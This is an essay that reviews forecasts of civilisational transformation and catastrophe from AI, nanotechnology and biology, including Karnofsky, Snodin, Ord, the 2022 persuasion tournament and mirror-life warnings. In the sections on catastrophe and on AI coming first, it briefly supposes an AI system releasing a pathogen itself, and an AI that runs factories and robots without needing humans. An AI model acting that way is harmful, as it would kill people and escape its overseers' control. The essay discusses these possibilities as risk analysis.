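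He put little weight on surveys of experts. The best available one, from 2014, had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10 per cent chance of machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. Their dates could be too early, because people who work on AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, or too late, because they may have ignored how fast the field was growing.

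Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were his friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic. The main question was how many separate discoveries AI still needed. If reading papers, choosing research questions and designing experiments each required a different method, progress would probably be slow, but if the brain reused a few basic methods, a few discoveries might be enough for nearly everything.

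Recent results made the second possibility believable. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, had reduced the error rate in a well-known image recognition contest from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.6 per cent in 2015, compared with 5.1 per cent for a trained person. Similar methods had improved speech recognition and produced AlphaGo. Karnofsky thought one to three more equally important breakthroughs might be enough for transformative AI.

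That part of his reasoning now looks right, since language models are much closer to the second possibility than to the first. The forecast is harder to judge. If the 10 per cent had been spread evenly over the twenty years, reaching 2026 without transformative AI would reduce the chance for the remaining ten years to about 5 per cent. But AI progress since the forecast is a good reason to think the chance was not evenly spread.

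### Why he ranked AI first

Besides advances in biology, energy and manufacturing, Karnofsky's list of other developments that could transform civilisation includes several that involve no new machine at all:

- social science good enough to design institutions that dramatically change how people think and live
- global catastrophes, especially pandemics and the worst cases of climate change
- dramatic shifts in relations between countries
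- dramatic shifts in cultural values

He did not believe that most of these were much more likely than transformative AI over the next twenty years. That still allows some of them to be as likely as AI, or slightly more likely. He gave no probability for any item on the list, and he admitted that he had not investigated many of them to his own satisfaction.

He put AI first because it combined three things he found together in no other field: fast progress, a plausible account of how a few more breakthroughs could complete the work, and no definite obstacle that anyone could name. He also thought that AI might speed up most of the other developments, and that it especially needed charitable funding. The last reason concerns where a donor's money does most good, so it isn't evidence about which technology will arrive first.

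The point about obstacles is open to question. Researchers in the life sciences can usually list the difficult steps and estimate how long the experiments and approvals will take. If nobody can do the same for transformative AI, that may only mean that nobody knows how to build it. Karnofsky partly accepted this, since he thought it highly possible that his advisers had missed many important problems. But AI has not yet run into a problem that stopped it for long, which so far supports his point.

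Karnofsky's main exception was pandemics, which he thought might well be more likely than transformative AI. He also allowed that a big change in politics or culture might be more likely, depending on what counts as "dramatic". Covid-19 arrived less than four years later. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population, while Muehlhauser's threshold for a lasting reversal was 15 per cent. Karnofsky was right to expect a pandemic, but Covid-19 was far too small to count as a transformation.

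Karnofsky made two side predictions to show what he considered less likely than transformative AI. He gave at most a 5 per cent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat by 2036, judged by what people buy. He gave the same figure for a drug that would make many kinds of cancer as manageable as the pill Gleevec made one form of leukaemia.

Both predictions look sound at the halfway point. Investment in cultivated meat has collapsed and its costs remain uncertain, and no single drug yet works that well across many cancers. These predictions are the closest his essay comes to a numerical forecast for biotechnology, but neither event would transform civilisation. The predictions show that he expected slow progress in two difficult projects, but not how likely he thought a wider revolution in biology was.

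### Snodin's estimate for nanotechnology

Molecular manufacturing is the only rival route with a published probability and an explanation of how it was reached. In 2022 Ben Snodin estimated a 4 to 5 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040. He counted any technology that uses nanoscale machines and roughly matches the manufacturing power of the grade he called "consequential", even if the machines are softer or less mechanical than Drexler's.

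Most of the estimate comes from futures in which transformative AI arrives first. Snodin multiplied three guesses:

- a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is physically feasible
- a 40 per cent chance that someone then builds it by 2040, if both of the above are true

The product is 3.2 per cent. He added a 1 to 2 per cent chance that nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI coming first.

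The table shows how the total changes if only the chance of transformative AI varies. The second row is Snodin's own estimate, and the other rows are calculated from it. His 1 to 2 per cent covers only futures in which AI does not come first, so it shrinks as those futures become less likely.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2040 | Nanotechnology after AI | Nanotechnology without AI first | Total |
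|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.2–2.4% | 1.2–2.4% |
| 16% | 3.2% | 1–2% | 4–5% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6–1.2% | about 11% |
| 90% | 18% | 0.1–0.2% | about 18% |

In Snodin's version, AI accounts for between three-fifths and three-quarters of the total forecast for nanotechnology. With a 50 per cent chance of AI by 2040, it accounts for about nine-tenths. Someone could therefore more than double the forecast without learning anything new about nanotechnology. The true effect might be larger, because a higher chance of AI by 2040 usually means that AI would come earlier, leaving more time to build the factories.

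The result depends less on opinions about the physics than on the figure for AI. Snodin's guess about feasibility moved between 20 and 70 per cent. With his figure for AI held fixed, that range changes the first part of the estimate from 1.3 to 4.5 per cent. Raising the AI figure from 16 to 50 per cent adds more than twice as much.

*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a career-guidance profile, repeats Snodin's estimate of 4 to 5 per cent. It adds that automated research might bring the technology much sooner, but that automating research would itself be transformative. The estimate of 1 to 2 per cent is therefore the relevant one for comparing routes.

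Even that number is the probability that a technology arrives, while "transformative AI" is defined by its effect. Snodin thought that if advanced nanotechnology came within twenty years and before transformative AI, there was about a 70 per cent chance that its effects would be very dramatic. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.7 to 1.4 per cent chance of such effects from nanotechnology, compared with his 16 per cent for AI. On his figures, AI was therefore 11 to 23 times as likely to bring about such a change by 2040. The comparison favours nanotechnology, because his dramatic effects include new weapons and faster computers, which might not transform civilisation.

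### How firm are these numbers?

Snodin called his figures very made up and unstable. One reader with technical objections put the chance without transformative AI below one in 10,000, at least a hundred times lower than Snodin's estimate. He thought the work would require a small number of researchers to make several successive breakthroughs, without profits or an arms race to fund them. He argued that even a huge government programme would have to solve problems of chemistry, assembly, control and power within about three generations of graduate students. Snodin agreed that the field was not on course to succeed by 2040 and said he was not especially convinced by his own number.

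A better test is his expectation that the technology would arrive only after a long and obvious period of development, perhaps with many companies and university groups working on it, as in AI today. Nothing like that had appeared by 2026. Its absence with less than fourteen years left should lower the estimate for 2040, except in futures where AI greatly speeds up the research.

Snodin gave a median date of 2110 for advanced nanotechnology, assuming it is feasible. He could not give a median without that assumption, because if something has less than a 50 per cent chance of being possible, there is no year by which it has a 50 per cent chance of existing.

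In 2013, Robin Hanson had forecast a later date. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration, and concluded that it had one to three centuries to go. At a steady pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years, somewhat less than he concluded.

Hanson called Drexler one of his heroes and thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. However, he complained that Drexler had argued carefully that the technology was possible without arguing that it would come soon or suddenly. A finished molecular factory could make things very quickly, but the first one could still take a long time to develop. Jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but the first jets came well over a century after the first steam engines.

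The two forecasters agree more about the past than the future. Snodin thought the field had covered perhaps 10 per cent of the distance in 35 years. At that rate the remaining 90 per cent would take 315 years, but his median is less than 90 years away, so he must expect progress to speed up greatly, through AI or a much larger research effort. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly accepted the long estimate if human minds do the work, but expected a shorter one if machine intelligence does a large part of it.

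Open Philanthropy found little consensus in its review on whether the technology is feasible, or when, if ever, anyone might develop it. Forecasts for the same event range from under 0.01 per cent to 2 per cent, which is consistent with that finding.

### What the play-money markets show

The highest probabilities come from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Several of its markets use Snodin's definitions, and all of them ask about the period before 2040:

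- Manifold's *Will atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, on the simplest grade, stood at 59 per cent in March 2025, with three traders.
- Manifold's *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, on the most demanding grade, stood at 45 per cent in April 2025, with 19 traders.
- Manifold's *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* stood at 53 per cent in February 2026, with 36 traders.
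- Manifold's *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, on the middle grade, stood at 41 per cent in May 2026, with 13 traders.

These prices are about ten times Snodin's total, and they seem inconsistent with each other. A consequential system has to be a complex system that is also cheap and fast, so it cannot be more likely than a complex system, yet its price was four points higher. The two prices are a year apart, which could explain the difference, but nothing happened in that year that would obviously make molecular factories less likely.

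Different definitions explain part of the gap with Snodin. In the market on complex systems, a machine qualifies if 99.9 per cent of its atoms are in the right place, so a device with 180 million atoms could have 180,000 of them wrong. The factory has to produce only 1 per cent of its own weight a day, while Snodin's consequential grade requires about 33 times as much. The examples of success also include protein structures for delivering drugs, so traders may expect a generous judge to accept something much less impressive than Drexler's factory.

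Incentives probably matter more. By May 2026 people had traded only 259 units of play money in that market, about a quarter of what Manifold offered each new user for free. Someone certain that the answer was no could pay 59 units for a bet worth 100 in 2040, a return of about 4 per cent a year in a currency with little use. If the price had fallen to 10 per cent, they would earn less than 1 per cent a year. Unless traders expect others to push the price down soon, they can do better with questions that end next month.

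The only argument posted under the market supports a lower probability than its price implies. A user observed that the chip manufacturer TSMC has spent enormous sums on making smaller structures, and that at the past rate of shrinkage they would not reach atomic scale by 2040. The 2006 National Research Council committee made a similar calculation, which reached atomic scale in about 2046, and only for chips. The markets are therefore very weak evidence that nanotechnology is more likely than Snodin thought.

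### Routes without a forecast

Expert panels have compared AI mainly with past technologies. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how important AI would be by 2040. The median answer put it level with electricity or the car. The panel gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the industrial revolution. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, electricity was transformative but not radically so. A typical panellist therefore considered a civilisational transformation by 2040 possible but less likely than not. The question did not cover any rival to AI.

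Most of those rivals appear to have no published probability. McKinsey estimated what biotechnology might be worth, but not the chance that it would transform civilisation. Neither Shulman and Bostrom nor Millidge put a probability on a transformation led by enhanced people. Binder and Forethought gave no forecast for self-building industry without advanced AI. Karnofsky's 10 per cent includes narrow AI that transforms one important science, but he did not estimate that part separately.

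Forecasters write about AI partly because it attracts money and attention, and they ask few questions about technologies that nobody is funding, so the lack of forecasts for these other routes is not evidence that they are unlikely. For enhanced intelligence, the time children take to grow up lets us fill in some of the missing estimates. Children selected as embryos today will still be too young to do research in 2040, so any forecast for that year can safely put their contribution close to zero.

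Cheap energy and automated factories have no such built-in delay. Forecasters could compare them with AI by predicting whether the world economy will double in under eight years, and do so before AI can do most paid jobs. The doubling would count whichever technology caused it, so nobody would have to agree on definitions of a molecular factory or general intelligence.

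## Forecasts of catastrophe from AI, biology and nanotechnology

A change as large as the industrial revolution could be harmful. An engineered plague or a war with new kinds of weapons could alter how people live as much as any invention has, and humanity might never recover. Since 2008, researchers have published several sets of estimates that compare AI and engineered pathogens as possible causes of catastrophe. The early sets also included nanotechnology. No other forecasts compare these technologies so directly, but these estimates give the chance of catastrophe, which can be very different from the chance of a transformation.

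### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, participants at a Future of Humanity Institute conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers for disasters of three sizes.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
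|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were as likely as AI to kill everyone, and more likely to kill a million people. They seem to have expected AI to do either little damage or total damage, since they put the chance of it causing extinction at half the chance of it killing a million people. The ratio was a fifth for nanotechnology weapons and a fifteenth for engineered pandemics.

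Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. They also did not say how many people took part.

### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is 1 in 6. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing one, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each.

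Ord's book gives no separate estimate for nanotechnology. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that he grouped it with dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He therefore thought nanotechnology at most a fifth as likely as AI to cause one. He gave unforeseen man-made dangers a higher chance, 1 in 30.

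Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put AI at about 3 to 30 per cent and engineered pandemics at about 1 to 10 per cent, so even his ranking of the two is uncertain. The commentary doubts that anyone can know such risks even to within a factor of three. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), by a data scientist, also disputes the order and treats climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as more worrying than rogue AI.

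Four years later, Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* reviewed what had changed but gave no new numbers. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. The evidence on pandemics and AI was mixed. Scientists had developed Covid-19 vaccines in about a year, but language models might help more people engineer a pathogen. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from what people write, but the world's largest companies had begun to race each other to develop AI.

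He explained that he usually rounds to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the risks had moved that far. With that rounding, his estimate for AI would have to rise from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 3 before the published number changed. In a later interview with The Generalist, he still put the total risk at about 1 in 6.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The most careful comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's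 population below 5,000.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

Rose Hadshar and the organisers summarise the results for AI and nuclear war, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers those for pathogens. The table compares the tournament's medians for extinction with the earlier estimates. Ord's estimates are not strictly comparable, because they cover the period to 2120 and include outcomes other than extinction.

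| Cause | Oxford survey, 2008 | *The Precipice*, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts on each subject, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Nanotechnology | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accidents) | under 2% | not asked | not asked |

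The estimate for AI is higher than the estimate for engineered pathogens in every column. It is 2.5 to 3 times as high in three columns, and 38 times as high in the superforecasters' column. The estimates themselves vary much more. For example, Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'.

The ranking of risks depends on the size of the disaster, however. Superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4 per cent against 2.13 per cent), but only a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. Karnofsky's exception for pandemics does not contradict the table, because he was considering the next twenty years and included disasters far short of extinction.

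The figures for pathogens are less reliable than those for AI. The organisers' funders feared that a long discussion of deadly pathogens would produce dangerous ideas, so participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Only seven biology experts completed the second survey, so their median of 1 per cent is one person's answer. Eight of the original fourteen biology experts were graduate students.

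### Why the two groups disagreed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of debate, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came.

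The way the experts were chosen may have raised their estimates. About 42 per cent of the experts and 9 per cent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, but nobody tested this.

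Superforecasters may expect too little change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results on the 38 questions that now have answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters and experts gave average probabilities of 9.7 per cent and 24.6 per cent, respectively, to what happened. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

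The same caution made the superforecasters more accurate on energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply extending existing trends. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. The results therefore justify some doubt about the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but they do not show that the experts' figures are right.

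Newer surveys have not settled the question. The median respondent to a February 2026 survey put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 per cent, but all 59 respondents had attended the same event.

### What happened to nanotechnology?

The tournament had no question on nanotechnology. Some participants mentioned nanobots, along with bioweapons and nuclear weapons, but only when discussing how AI might kill people. Fourteen years earlier, nanotechnology had been rated the joint leading cause of extinction.

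The choice of respondents probably explains part of the high figure in 2008. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* records that nanotechnology was on the programme of the Oxford conference. Four months later Sandberg gave the opening address at a similar meeting in California, and IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, lists the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology among the sponsors. People who have just heard experts describe a danger can imagine it easily and may overestimate it. Sandberg and Bostrom said this bias had probably affected their results.

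New evidence explains less than one might expect. Progress towards Drexler's factory was slow after 2008, but Jones and the National Research Council had published the main doubts by then. No later laboratory result could have shown that weapons built decades afterwards would be harmless. The new evidence about AI was stronger, because AI had improved so much by 2022 that it was an obvious subject for any such forecasting exercise.

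The 5 per cent looks high beside Snodin's forecast. He gives even odds that advanced nanotechnology is feasible and, if it is, a median arrival date of 2110. Together, these estimates imply less than a 25 per cent chance that it exists by 2100. For its weapons to have a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction by then, they would have to kill everyone in more than a fifth of the cases where the technology arrives in time.

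Some of the change may only be a different way of counting. Snodin and Kurzweil both came to expect that advanced AI would arrive first and help to build nanotechnology. Someone who agrees will count a nanobot disaster as one caused by AI. Part of the old estimate for nanotechnology may now be included in the estimate for AI. Nobody can say how much, because the organisers did not ask about nanotechnology separately.

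### Mirror life

Mirror organisms are a newer biological danger that none of these exercises covered by name. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses one form of each almost exclusively. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, for example, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the most plausible first example would be a bacterium.

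In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and 35 co-authors warned against creating mirror bacteria. They argued that defences against ordinary bacteria depend on the shapes of molecules. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might therefore fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If one escaped, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in many species. They said that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

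Two members of the group wrote for Think Global Health that it included two Nobel laureates and that mirror organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that making a mirror organism had previously been a long-term goal for several of the scientists. Their warning is more credible because they were arguing against their own research ambitions.

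The main scientific reply is that nobody knows how a mirror bacterium would behave. It would find fewer usable nutrients. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, from the Russian-language news site KZ24, British government advisers noted that its reversed molecules might help it evade the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting cells. These points make disaster less certain, but they do not show that an escaped bacterium would die out.

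Other critics worry more that caution could block useful work. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Speakers at a workshop organised by CSPO, a policy centre at Arizona State University, discussed how to regulate the field without exaggerating the danger or holding back useful research. The 2024 warning largely avoids this conflict because it opposes only living mirror organisms. A ban on those would sacrifice little of the known benefit, which is a good reason to accept it even if the disaster is unlikely. Deciding which other research to restrict is harder, since work on mirror molecules may also help researchers create mirror organisms.

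The response so far has consisted mostly of meetings and recommendations:

- Scientists planned follow-up meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, as *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* reported. The National University of Singapore hosted an international conference in September 2026.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that mirror cells might spread past natural barriers, with possibly catastrophic results. The World Health Organization thinks they are at least about a decade away.
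- In July 2026 the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It also has a factual introduction for officials by Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.
- Commentators have proposed that governments refuse to fund such work, screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and restrict the help that AI systems can give.

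None of these steps legally prevents a laboratory from trying. There is still time to agree on rules if the estimates of a decade or more are right. Agreement should be easier because no industry depends on mirror organisms.

Mirror life also shows why a list of known dangers can be incomplete. The tournament ended two years before the warning, and perhaps none of its forecasters thought of mirror bacteria when answering questions about engineered pathogens. Ord included an allowance for unforeseen dangers to cover cases like this.

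### Why nobody can check the estimates

A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on hundreds of days can check whether it rained on about 30 per cent of them. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be checked this way, because nobody would be left to do so if extinction happened, and survival is consistent with almost any estimate.

Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to show which group in the tournament was right. Superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 91 per cent and experts 80 per cent. If the two groups had seemed equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds in favour of the superforecasters would then be 0.91 to 0.80, and the chance that they were right would have risen only from 50 to 53 per cent.

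The organisers therefore also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The best predictors gave lower estimates. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. However, superforecasters form a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so this may only show that the top fifth knew the others well.

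Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent in one version, but 1 in 15 million when people saw different examples and answered in odds. A member of the institute's staff thought this would affect experts and superforecasters much less, because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. Nobody had tested that, and even a small part of the effect could account for the whole gap between the two groups.

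Only forecasts of natural pandemics can be partly checked against history, because catastrophes from AI and engineered pathogens have no past rate to start from. Several teams calculated from past epidemics that a natural pathogen had a 20 to 24 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters gave 3.63 per cent, mainly because they expected modern medicine to help, an assumption that others can examine and dispute.

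The forecasts also depended on participants' guesses about which safety policies governments would adopt, so two people who agreed completely about the technology could still give different numbers. If governments ban mirror bacteria and no disaster follows, that will not show the warning was wrong. Williams suggests asking for forecasts under particular policies instead, to estimate how much each policy might help.

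### One disaster with two causes

If someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people, the disaster belongs under both AI and biology. Suppose that half of the experts' 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI comes from engineered pathogens, and that they did not include it in their 1 per cent for biology. Counting those cases under biology instead would reduce AI to 1.5 per cent and raise biology to 2.5 per cent. Biology would then rank above AI, without any change in the experts' beliefs about what will happen.

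The biology experts may have had such cases in mind. Their median forecast was that nobody would kill 100,000 people with a bioweapon by 2050, but they gave engineered pathogens a 3 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests they may not have connected the two answers, or may have been thinking of other ways it could happen, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

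The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, estimated part of the overlap between AI and biological risk. In it, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert thought the annual risk would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI could match teams of experts at solving practical problems in virology. By that estimate, AI would account for four-fifths of the new total, although a pathogen would cause the deaths. Conditional forecasts like this are more useful than separate totals for AI and biology because they show how much one adds to the other.

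### Ruin and transformation

A high chance of catastrophe does not imply a high chance of transformation, or the reverse. Nuclear war could kill billions of people without providing any new way to produce things. Estimates of the risk from engineered pathogens leave out everything biotechnology might do for health, so they are weak evidence of how far biology could improve life.

Not every catastrophe in the tournament would count as a civilisational transformation. The tournament's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, which is below the 15 per cent at which Muehlhauser would begin to worry seriously about a lasting reversal.

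After the tournament, the organisers asked a question about AI that separates the two probabilities. They told participants to assume that by 2070 world output in some year would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 per cent. On that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert 3 per cent. Both groups therefore thought humanity would most likely survive an economic transformation through AI.

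The same answers give a rough upper limit on how likely superforecasters thought such a transformation was. Among those who answered the later survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225 per cent without assuming the transformation would happen, and was 1 per cent if it did. A person who held both median views could give the transformation at most a 22.5 per cent chance, since a higher chance multiplied by 1 per cent would exceed 0.225 per cent. Nobody asked the matching question about biology or nanotechnology, so we cannot tell from the forecasts of catastrophe which technology is most likely to transform civilisation.

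## How the routes depend on one another

The routes to civilisational transformation may not be separate, because progress on one could speed up the others. AI could help to design proteins, solar panels and molecular machines. Molecular machines could in turn make faster computers for AI. *The slow road to digital matter* describes Kurzweil's plan to use them to read the state of a living brain so that software could copy it. Which technology gets the credit then depends on which arrives first. If AI invented the first molecular factory unaided and that factory transformed production, Karnofsky's definition would count the result as transformative AI, whereas a factory that people built first would be a rival route.

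### If AI comes first

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can direct laboratory equipment, and runs as millions of copies that each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would be more than a general intelligence, and the 5 to 10 years begin only once it exists. The results he expects include the end of most cancer and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Adding 75 years to life would be about twice the gain since the pre-industrial era, so medicine alone would transform civilisation.

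Amodei, who runs Anthropic and once worked as a biologist, thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing and genome sequencing. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks most such discoveries do not depend on each other, so AI could pursue many at once and make them at least ten times as fast.

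This evidence is suggestive at best. People who make several discoveries may also have the best laboratories, and a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may not have been obvious beforehand.

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The two views are consistent if there is a fixed delay at the start. Building new laboratories and running the first rounds of experiments takes time however clever the researchers are, but much of the work could then proceed in parallel.

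Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster formerly at Open Philanthropy, expects faster and broader change. She has written that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after it starts inventing things. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that the world of 2050 could well be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers.

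She does not expect AI to jump straight to nanotechnology. She thinks AI will probably surpass every human expert at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. With human workers helping at first, it might need only another year or two to control enough robots to mine materials, run chip factories and repair its own equipment. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that by then the AI would learn new physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main limits would be how widely people had installed it and how many robots it had.

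Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* contrasts her view with that of the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks AI may never become self-sufficient in this way. They disagree partly about tacit knowledge, the skill that workers pick up by doing a job and never write down. If much of chip-making depends on it, AI would have to learn on the factory floor and could learn only as fast as the factory runs.

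### The missing half of the argument

Denain and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in July 2026, use Cotra's claim about nanotechnology as their main example of an argument with a gap. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. But although forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, they have rarely worked out how difficult any particular technology would be to build. *The future will be weirder than that*, for example, lists molecular nanotechnology and digital minds among the results of superintelligent AI, and gives a slowdown in AI progress as the only other plausible future.

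Denain and Ho propose that some researchers fill the gap in three steps:

1. Choose one technology and define it concretely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would need to develop the technology, or what resources it would take.

Amodei comes closer to this than Cotra, because he specifies the AI and lists the likely causes of delay. But his estimate covers all of biology and rests on his own judgement.

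Denain and Ho expect critics to say that the future is too uncertain for such work, and they answer with two past successes. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these cases because they worked. The cases also support the first two steps better than the third, because both men showed that a technology was possible but not how long it would take to develop.

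Another objection is that nobody can model a mind much cleverer than their own. Denain and Ho suggest considering a billion AI systems that merely match the best human experts. If those systems could build molecular factories within a few years, cleverer ones could too. Even if they could not, cleverer systems might find a way, but the result would at least show which extra abilities Cotra's forecast depends on.

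### The limit set by physical work

A simple calculation shows why the difficulty of the technology matters so much. If thinking takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI makes that part *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose thinking takes 30 per cent of a project's time, and the rest goes to building equipment, running experiments and waiting for results. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 1.43 times faster. If thinking took 90 per cent of the time, AI that was 100 times faster would make the project about nine times faster.

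The result is different if AI also shortens the physical work. Simulation can replace some experiments, other experiments can run at the same time, and robots can work through the night. The table applies these changes one after another to a ten-year project, assuming for illustration that each of the last three halves the remaining physical work.

| Change | Thinking | Physical work | Overall speed-up |
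|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 7 years | 1 |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 11 days | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Simulation replaces half of the experiments | 11 days | 3.5 years | 2.8 |
| More experiments run in parallel | 11 days | 21 months | 5.6 |
| Robots work day and night | 11 days | 10.5 months | 11 |

All three halvings together produce roughly the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects in biology, but they would deliver nanotechnology in Cotra's year or two only if the remaining work is fairly short. At the low end of Hanson's estimate, human researchers would need another century to build a molecular factory, and the same improvements would cut that to about nine years. Finishing in two years would require doing the physical work about 41 times faster, rather than 8.

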